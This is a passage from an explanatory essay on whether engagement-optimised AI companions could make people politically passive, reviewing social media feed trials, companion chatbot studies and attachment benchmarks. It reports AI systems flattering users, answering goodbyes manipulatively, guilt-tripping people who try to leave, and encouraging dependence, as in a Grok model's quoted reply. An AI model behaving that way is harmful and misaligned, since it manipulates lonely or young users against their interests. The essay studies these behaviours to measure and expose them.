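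Such statements can be true but incomplete. In the same post, OpenAI said that it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Chai's experiment shows that a company can raise retention by almost 25 per cent while barely lengthening conversations, so a promise about time spent does not rule out engagement optimisation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. According to a *New York Times* investigation that November, the update had done well in tests because its users were more likely to come back, although staff had found it too flattering. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

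An outside auditor could check these promises by looking at what the company rewards. The labels used to train its reward models would show whether it counts continued conversation, return visits or user ratings as success. Records of past tests would show which version the company released when one increased use and another served users better. Staff bonuses tied to the number of daily users would also be relevant, even if the company had not trained any model on that number.

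Researchers without such access can repeat the farewell audit on any public app, since it requires no permission. The audit would show how a companion behaves but not why, and a company could remove the manipulative goodbyes while still training on return visits. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Those records would help measure harm, but only training labels and test records could confirm what a company optimises for.

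## Randomised trials of social media feeds

Randomised trials can measure how a product affects its users, whereas training labels and test records would show only what the company rewards. So far researchers have run these trials mostly on social media, which companies have tuned for engagement for much longer than chatbots. Users who leave a product should start to demand more if it was keeping them quiet, and become quieter if it was stirring them up.

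### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on nearly 2,900 Facebook users recruited before the 2018 American midterm elections. Most were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in return for $102 or less, and the researchers paid a random subset of them to do so. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with family and friends and partly watching television alone. By the end they were slightly happier and their political views were less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

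A much larger trial followed before the 2020 presidential election. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms and paid for the study but could not block the results. They paid 27 per cent of the participants $150 to stay off one platform for the last six weeks of the campaign. The others received $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the two groups were treated differently for five weeks.

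| Effect of leaving | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the trial | 2,897 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Difference in time off | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Well-being | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Political polarisation | Fell | No clear change | No clear change |
| Political participation | No clear change | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Voter turnout | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

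The numerical effects are in standard deviations, and all are small. The well-being figures for 2020 come from a later paper on the same trial. Leaving Facebook in 2020 also lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.10 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 higher than other participants.

### Less participation after leaving

The fall in participation in 2020 counts against the pacification claim. If Facebook had been keeping people occupied and content, those who left should have had more time and more reason to get involved. Allcott and colleagues counted how many of six political activities each person had done: attending a protest or rally, giving money to a campaign, signing an online petition, trying to persuade someone how to vote, posting about politics, and talking about it. People who left Facebook did fewer of them. The effect was larger among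 the heaviest users, the opposite of what one would expect if long hours on Facebook had been suppressing their interest in politics.

However, the fall came mainly from posting about politics and signing petitions online. People without Facebook cannot post on it and see fewer petitions, but they may care about the issues as much as before. So the trial is good evidence that Facebook gives people a way to make political demands, but weaker evidence that it makes them want to demand more. There was no sign of the rise in offline activity that the pacification claim predicts. Turnout, which the researchers checked against official records, hardly changed, and an effect larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction is unlikely.

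A defender of the pacification claim could reply that the participants gave up only one app and kept the others on their phones. Those who left Instagram moved more than half of the time they saved to other social apps, and those who left Facebook moved about a quarter. The trial also took place during a presidential campaign, when politics was hard to avoid, and its volunteers were more interested in civic matters than the average user. Five weeks may also be too short to undo habits that formed over ten years.

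Most people went back to Facebook and Instagram after the payments ended, but they used them less. Over the following weeks, people who had left Facebook spent on average 23 per cent less time on it than the comparison group, and the figure for Instagram was 15 per cent. The 2018 trial found a similar drop, and also found that people put a lower price on Facebook after a month without it. Part of Facebook's hold on people was therefore habit, which a few weeks away could weaken.

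### Angrier posts than users wanted

Leaving a platform removes everything on it, including friends' photographs and local news. To isolate the effect of tuning a feed for engagement, researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts from accounts the user follows.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts each feed would have shown to each of 806 users, who then rated all the posts in a shuffled order. Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, though slightly happier too. For political posts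 alone, the effect on anger was by far the strongest.

Users rated the political posts in Twitter's ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed when asked whether they would like to see more posts like each one. Across all subjects, they preferred the ranked feed by only 0.06 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that looked only at time spent would conclude that its users were getting what they wanted.

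Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the feed showed the posts people said they wanted. It would be less angry, mainly because it would have fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents would stay about the same. Following people's stated wishes could therefore make the feed more comfortable and less challenging, and the same might happen with an AI companion trained on user ratings.

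None of this proves that anger keeps people on the site. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly. They had 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube install a browser extension, which hid rude or hostile posts from a random part of the group for six weeks. The people who had these posts hidden from them spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. In ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), one of the researchers connects the idea to older psychology research, which found that negative events affect behaviour more strongly than positive ones.

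### Changing the order of posts

Newer experiments use language models to classify posts as they arrive and reorder them, so that users see more or less of one kind of content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; revised version published in *Science*, November 2025). The software flagged any political post that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. For one week, it moved these posts much further down some participants' feeds and added extra ones at random places in other participants' feeds.

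People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported about 5 points less anger out of 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts and about 5 points more when they saw more. Neither change affected how calm people said they felt, and there was no clear difference in their emotions after the trial.

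In a second experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people were assigned to the normal feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives from September 2024 to February 2025. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults down. Another added articles from 95 news sources with varied political leanings. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by 1.5 degrees. In the United States, that gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. A change by the platforms themselves might therefore have a larger effect.

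The gentler feeds barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. People reported slightly worse experiences, particularly with the versions that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes, but their well-being did not change. Accounts of the shorter X experiment differ on whether hostile posts affected time spent. The 2024 text reports no clear difference, while ScienceBlog reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X.

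These experiments weaken the idea that a company has to keep its users angry to retain them. Hostile posts may hold some attention, but X could show many fewer of them and lose almost no engagement. This makes it a little more plausible that optimising for engagement could pacify users as a by-product, because a profitable feed could also be fairly mild.

Disliking the other party is different from making demands of the government. A laid-off driver who stops hating the other party's voters may find it easier to join some of them in asking for retraining. Conversely, a feed that kept unemployed people angry with one another could protect a government, as rivalry between racing factions sometimes protected an emperor. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, but their main results do not cover protests, petitions or demands for work or benefits.

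### Switching the ranked feed on and off

X's ranked feed shows more entertainment and less news than its chronological one, so at first sight it should make people less political. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested what it does. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The team also recorded what some of the participants saw in each:

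| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
| News organisations | 27% | 11% |
| Political activists | 22% | 27% |

People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their political opinions shifted. Of this group, 25 per cent called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their dislike of the other party and their satisfaction with life did not change. The extra entertainment had not cut them off from politics, because activists' posts replaced some of the lost news.

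Moving people the other way, from the ranked to the chronological feed, had no clear effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these users had already followed accounts that the ranked feed had shown them, and kept seeing those accounts after the ranking stopped. This may also explain why an earlier trial that replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election reduced use but did not change political attitudes. The two switches could also have had different effects because the 24 per cent of users who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial differed from the rest in ways the study did not measure.

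If the suggested explanation is right, trials that switch something off will tend to underestimate the effects it has already had. This also applies to the deactivation trials, although people who left Facebook did stop seeing the accounts they followed there. It is also a reason to start trials of companion chatbots with people who have never used one.

### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

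In all these trials, people kept using products that made them slightly less happy or showed them posts they did not want. One reason may be that everyone else was using these products. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking more than a thousand American college students two kinds of question about TikTok and Instagram. The first was how much money they would want for deactivating their own account for four weeks while the other students kept theirs. The second was how much they would want, or be willing to pay, for all the students at their university to deactivate, themselves included. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might act on their answers.

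| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount the student would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

Economists often use the first kind of answer to measure how much good a product does. By that measure, TikTok would be worth $59,000 over four weeks to a university with 1,000 users. The second kind of answer implies a loss of $28,000 instead, because the average user would be $28 better off if nobody had the app.

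A student can sensibly use TikTok while wishing it did not exist. The average user is $28 worse off than they would be at a university without TikTok. A student who quits while others stay loses another $59, for a total of about $87, so using the app limits the loss. The total is approximate because people usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. According to the NBER summary of the study by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

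Use is therefore poor evidence of benefit when other people's use leaves those who stay away worse off. Two companies could report the same number of daily users even if people use one product because they enjoy it and the other because they are afraid of missing out. Many students do like TikTok, which the averages don't show, and university students probably feel more pressure to join than older people do.

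This pressure is weaker for companion chatbots. Someone who refuses one doesn't miss party invitations or the jokes their friends share. But if most of a person's friends started spending their evenings with companions, that person would have fewer people to go out with and might get a companion too. That would be a similar trap, but harder to notice, because each user would seem to have made a private choice.

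### Feeds with and without an audience

Angry posts rank higher on a shared feed because insults attract replies and replies raise a post's score. Writers who notice this have a reason to post more insults. A companion chatbot talks to one person, and nobody else can reply, take offence or share the conversation. Training it for engagement may therefore produce flattery, affection or unfinished stories more often than outrage. The trials on X cannot show how such a chatbot would affect people's anger.

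Even so, people can get angry without an audience. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues became angrier just from reading. If a viewer spent longer watching clips that featured corrupt officials, a system generating clips for that viewer would probably make more of them. An AI companion can also agree with its user every evening that the landlord is a crook.

A private product gives its users no one to act with. The Facebook users who left in 2020 signed fewer petitions and wrote fewer political posts, because a shared platform had given them somewhere to do both. The young Nepalis who brought down their government had found one another on TikTok and Discord. Someone who moves from a shared feed to a generated one could stay just as angry but make fewer demands, because nobody would hear them. This would be pacification through displacement, which doesn't require anyone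 to be content. To test for it, researchers would have to randomly move some people from a shared feed to a private one and count the petitions, meetings and votes that followed.

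## Trials and long-term studies of companion chatbots

Conversations with companion chatbots are private, so most of what outsiders know about their use comes from surveys, whose results differ widely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults taken before a trial in spring 2025. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily, which would be about two million people across the UK adult population. Most had turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used an app designed for companionship. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults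 in December 2025. Of the regular chatbot users, 31 per cent sought personal and emotional support, which included help with decisions.

The newest figures for children come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published on 24 November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of these users, 53 per cent used chatbots for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or someone to talk to, so about 7 per cent of all children online used one for company. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35 per cent of the children who used chatbots did so every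 day, and that 64 per cent of adults had used one.

Surveys that ask whether people have ever used an AI companion produce much higher figures. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* takes its headline number from a survey by the Autonomy Institute, a think tank. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which about three quarters of teenagers had used one, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The three-quarters figure includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. The pacification claim is mainly about people who talk to a chatbot for company every day, and they are still a small minority.

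### Relief for an evening, and after a month

Lonely people seem to feel better after talking to a companion chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and three colleagues found that a session with one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. Daily sessions also lowered loneliness over a week. People seemed to benefit mainly because the chatbot made them feel heard. But someone could feel less lonely after a week of sessions without having made any friends.

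In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Over the four weeks, people became very slightly less lonely and spent very slightly less time socialising.

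Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT, so the time of year or simply being in a study could explain either change. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) make this point about the trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They also report its most widely quoted result, that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute minimum, so people who were already lonely may have talked more.

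Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ clearly in loneliness, social health or the effect on relationships with family and friends. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so the results make a dramatic change unlikely but do not rule out a modest one.

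After one week and after two, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players, about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the gap had closed by day 21. If Replika had satisfied people's need for others, it should have reduced that wish. Users who attributed more of a mind to the chatbot also reported larger, mostly good effects on their social lives, but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern.

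Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had carried on without being paid. In each group, 65 people answered. Forty had continued with the word games, and 26 of them were still playing. Fourteen had continued with Replika, and 6 of them were still chatting. In a review of the field, De Freitas notes that this complicates the view of companions as inherently addictive. But the participants had not gone looking for a companion, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of people who download one because they are lonely. The result also suggests that a simple daily game may keep ordinary people coming back more than an artificial friend does.

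### Setting the dose of warmth

Companion apps differ in many ways at once, so comparing two of them could not show what makes people attached. Kirk and colleagues used a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and varied how much it acted as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. Its replies ranged from cold and formal to ones in which it joked, described feelings and experiences as its own, and expressed personal interest in the user.

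They controlled this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues first used AI models to write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. A training process then found a list of numbers, the steering vector, that made the warmer replies more likely when the researchers added it to the activations in one of the middle layers, and less likely when they subtracted it:

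new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Here λ (lambda) is the dose. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of several thousand, activations of (2, −1), a vector of (0.4, 0.6) and a dose of 0.5 would give new activations of (2.2, −0.7). At a dose of 0, the model behaves as usual.

Instructing the model to be warm would have been easier, but users can override such an instruction by asking for a different style. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who did this halfway through a conversation, the warmth of models that relied on instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of the strongly steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

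In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses between −1 and +1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and people found the warmest version slightly off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. A typical model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, so companies that follow their users' immediate preferences could still make their models warmer before reaching the peak. The steered model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer, with its score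 on a sycophancy test rising from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but dependence looks much like wanting without liking. For example, a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year and still crave them just as much.

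Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after every conversation how engaging and likeable the model had been. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. All of the following ratings ran from 0 to 100:

| Rating | Relationship-seeking models compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
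| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, whole month | No clear difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +6 |
| Sees the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14 |

People liked the warm models more at first, but most of that difference disappeared, partly because they tired of the warm models and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study with a similar result for Mitsuku, a much simpler chatbot. Over seven short conversations in three weeks, 118 people came to like it less and told it less about themselves.

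Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week for all the models, and somewhat faster for the warm ones, but most of that rise came in the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants knew they would talk to the model again on Monday. On the fourth they were about to lose it, and people are often a little sad when something ends. The growth in wanting is therefore less certain than the fall in liking. A more convincing result is that people who had spent a month with a warm model said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, because the researchers had asked the same question before the trial. A single conversation did not have this effect.

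The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model, which took extra time, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. However, Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people between the two studies, and the number of goodbyes did not differ clearly between the warm and cold models.

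For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence is forming. That share is hard to interpret by itself, because random variation in the ratings would also put some people in this group. The comparison between models is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The figure was one in every 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. At that rate, a million users would include about 90,000 extra cases, though very few would meet a doctor's definition of addiction.

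The warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over time. After four weeks they had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. The trial was large enough that even a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. People who talked about their feelings ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who argued about policy.

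These comparisons are all between chatbots, so they cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. The trial recorded what participants said they wanted, but its fixed schedule gave them no chance to talk for three hours a night or to lose interest and stop, as most of the Replika users did once the payments ended.

The results are some evidence against the idea that companions will pacify people by making them content. A product that lifts someone's mood a little for half an hour, with a smaller effect each week, probably wouldn't make up for a lost career, though it could still take up their time.

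### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a November 2026 trial in which 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 did not. Those who gave it up became slightly less lonely than the others and interacted more with other people. If giving up AI had no effect on loneliness, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100.

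This fits displacement better than contentment, because if AI had been meeting participants' need for company, they should have felt lonelier without it. But they gave up AI for everything, including work, so companionship may have had little to do with the change. For example, someone who could no longer ask ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap may have had to ask a neighbour.

### A year with Character.AI

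None of these trials lasted longer than a month. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Of these, 331 were still using the app. People who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to have stayed, and a year later they relied on it more for company and told it more about themselves. This was true even of people who had not come for companionship.

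That is better evidence that companion apps keep their users over the long term than any of the trials provide. But everyone in the study had already used the app for more than a month when the study began, and half had used it for over a year, so it left out people who try a companion for a week and delete it. The study shows that a companion app can keep some people for years, but not what share of users stay that long.

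People who still used chatbots heavily after a year had slightly lower well-being, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to less time spent with other people. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive than others' spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

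Seeing fewer people and feeling worse could also lead people to use chatbots more. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with others only in the second survey, when they also measured chatbot use and well-being. If a woman's partner left her ten months after the first survey, by the second she might be seeing fewer people, feeling worse and talking to a chatbot every night. Her answers would look the same as those of someone whose chatbot use had replaced time with friends. The study adjusts for how happy participants were a year earlier, but this cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the break-up came later. Three or more surveys, a few months apart, could at least show which change came first.

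The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants, most of whom had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Random dropout would only make the results less precise, but dropout related to how people are doing could bias them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a year half of heavy users feel better and half feel worse, and the same is true of light users. If 80 per cent of the heavy users who feel better become too busy for surveys, and half of everyone else drops out, 71 per cent of the remaining heavy users will feel worse. The figure for light users will still be 50 per cent, so heavy use will appear harmful even though it had no effect.

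Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by using the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return, then adjusting the results. People with lower well-being at the start were more likely to come back. This method, known as a Heckman correction, works fairly well when the first survey captures the reasons people leave, but it cannot account for later changes, such as someone making new friends and no longer answering.

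A smaller study offers some evidence on how hard it would be to leave a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used a companion talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants at first saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. If much of the relationship comes from the user, a company that withdrew a companion might face less anger than the fight over Instagram would suggest, provided that users could find a substitute. But the participants kept their own companions throughout, and it is easier to grow attached to an additional chatbot than to replace a lost companion.

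### No measure of votes or protests

None of these trials and follow-ups measured whether people voted, protested, joined an organisation or contacted a politician. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a widespread shift towards AI companions could weaken the networks and trust that participation in social life depends on, but did not test this. Kirk and colleagues had about a thousand people debate UK policy with a chatbot for a month. They asked participants whether they supported the policies and how well informed they felt, but did not report whether anyone acted on their views.

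Most of the trials would have been too small to detect a change in voting anyway. If about 60 per cent of people normally vote, a trial would need about 9,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of 2 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold models, with about 800 people on each side, could have detected a change of about 7 points or more, and the Replika trial only a change of about 22 points or more. A few weeks with a chatbot could not plausibly change turnout that much. Petitions and attendance at meetings might be easier to study, if a companion affects them more strongly than it affects voting.

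### What people ask chatbots about politics

Some indirect evidence comes from what people already say to chatbots about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used software to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9 per cent had some political content. The definition was broad and included questions about benefits, courts and official forms, and a check by human readers showed that the software was more likely to overcount political messages than to undercount them.

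| What users wanted in political messages | Share |
|---|---|
| Information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Help with writing | 13.0% |
| A summary, translation or other work on a document | 11.8% |
| To express or argue an opinion | 9.4% |
| Mobilisation, party work, or help with an agency or the law | Just over 1% |

People hardly ever used these chatbots to organise others, as one would expect of a private chat. The three collections consist mostly of conversations that users of general-purpose assistants agreed to share, so they are not a sample of the public, and companion users may behave differently. In all three, longer conversations were more likely to be political. In the largest, the political share was 2.6 per cent when the user sent one message and 12.4 per cent when the user sent eleven or more. Long conversations with a chatbot therefore do not seem to displace political discussion.

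Many of the practical requests are demands on the state, or preparations for one. A laid-off driver who asks how to appeal against a benefit decision is still pressing a claim. Zu points out that such requests might otherwise have gone to a search engine, an agency's website, a human helper or nowhere. If the driver would otherwise have given up, the chatbot has led to a new demand, but if the driver would have gone to a union office, the appeal still goes in and the union loses a chance to recruit a member.

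Zu also examined how Americans' chatbot use changed when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. They did not talk to chatbots about politics much more often, but their political conversations became more opinionated, emotional and extreme. Conversations in other countries showed no such shift. People evidently take political anger to a chatbot. It is unknown whether this leaves them with less anger to take to a protest, as the safety-valve theory of the Roman games would predict.

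### Chatbots that ask for a signature

A chatbot can also urge people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes to a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the campaign.

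The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave slightly more of a small bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. The effects on signing are large for a few minutes of conversation, and are similar to or often larger than those of face-to-face canvassing in earlier studies. So talking to a machine does not in itself make people politically passive.

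The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people. Giving them information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by nearly 24 points. Across models and methods, there was no clear relationship between opinion change and the number of signatures. Companion studies that ask only about people's opinions could therefore miss pacification, since a pacified person keeps the opinion but stops acting on it.

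Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The laid-off driver who stays at home to play a game is this sort of person, and it seems a short conversation can sometimes move them to act. But signing a petition is much easier than going to a meeting every Thursday, and the researchers recorded signatures right after the conversation, so they could not see whether anyone stayed involved.

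Hackenburg and colleagues think getting people to talk to the AI may be the hardest part of using it in this way, since they had to pay their participants to do so. This problem doesn't arise with a companion whose user comes back every evening. When a user mentions a protest, the companion could be trained to encourage them, change the subject or suggest staying in, though Hackenburg and colleagues tested only encouragement.

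## Warning signs that could be measured

If a company trained its AI companion to change the subject whenever a user mentioned a protest, its staff could see this in the logs at once, but outsiders might notice nothing until attendance at meetings had been falling for years. Other signs are easier to observe from outside. The signs below follow from the five claims on which the risk depends, and each could also have an innocent cause.

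| What to measure | Claim it bears on | Who holds the data | Innocent cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether training rewards long use or return visits | A beneficiary | The company | People return to useful products |
| Whether users can leave with their data and without pressure | Harm and lock-in | Anyone with an account | Warnings prevent accidental deletion |
| Whether wanting a companion outlasts liking it | Lasting hold | Researchers, for a few weeks at a time | Grief or illness |
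| Hours with chatbots and hours with people | Quieting | Statistical agencies, in part | Users were already alone |
| Votes, memberships, strikes and petitions among heavy and similar light users | Quieting | Companies hold the usage data, and electoral offices and unions the rest | The government has met the demand |
| Share of state revenue that comes from labour | Lost bargaining power | Finance ministries | Ageing or a tax reform |
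| State spending on entertainment and on education | A beneficiary | Finance ministries | Fewer children |
| Whether entertainment stays open while political speech is closed | A beneficiary | Volunteers who test for blocked sites | Licensing rules |

### Products

A company's training target is the earliest of these signs because it exists before any user has changed. No industry-wide measurement exists, and few companion makers have disclosed as much about their targets as Chai did in 2023.

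Outsiders can test how hard it is to leave a service. A tester asks for a copy of their data, deletes the account, and records the number of steps, the waiting time and any message meant to change their mind. The closest measurement so far is the audit in which five popular apps responded manipulatively to 37 per cent of goodbyes, though it tested ending a chat rather than closing an account. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes chatbots that press people to keep their accounts by making them feel guilty about leaving a character.

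Users can download years of conversations with a companion and still lose the character they were talking to. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a company updates a companion's personality, even though they keep their accounts.

### Tests that score chatbots

Several research groups now score how chatbots respond to people who are growing attached to them. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies into those that reinforce companionship, those that maintain boundaries and those that do neither. It assesses one reply at a time, but attachment usually builds over many messages.

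In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) therefore tested longer conversations. A language model played one of four invented users, such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In some conversations the user grew steadily more attached over up to 12 exchanges, and ended up treating the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their life. In others the user treated the chatbot as a person, handed decisions over to it, or combined both behaviours with growing attachment. A second language model and the one that had played the users then scored every chatbot reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user.

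The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight chatbots that were free to consumers in April 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model from xAI. Another Grok model told a dependent user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Large and small models from the same company scored alike, so how a company trains its models probably matters more than their size.

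The main judge, which had also simulated the users, was an Anthropic model, but the second judge, from OpenAI, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order. The size of the differences between chatbots depended much more on the judge. The highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest with one judge and 2.4 times with the other. The judges also gave different results in 10 of 24 tests of whether a user's pressure had made a chatbot's replies worse. A regulator could use such scores to rank products, but a pass mark would be hard to justify.

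*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in six-turn conversations. The models avoided harmful behaviour in only 35 per cent of tests on the criteria for emotional dependence. Such behaviour included expressing longing for the user and undermining the user's other relationships. The models claimed to have feelings about the user more often when the simulated user was a teenager.

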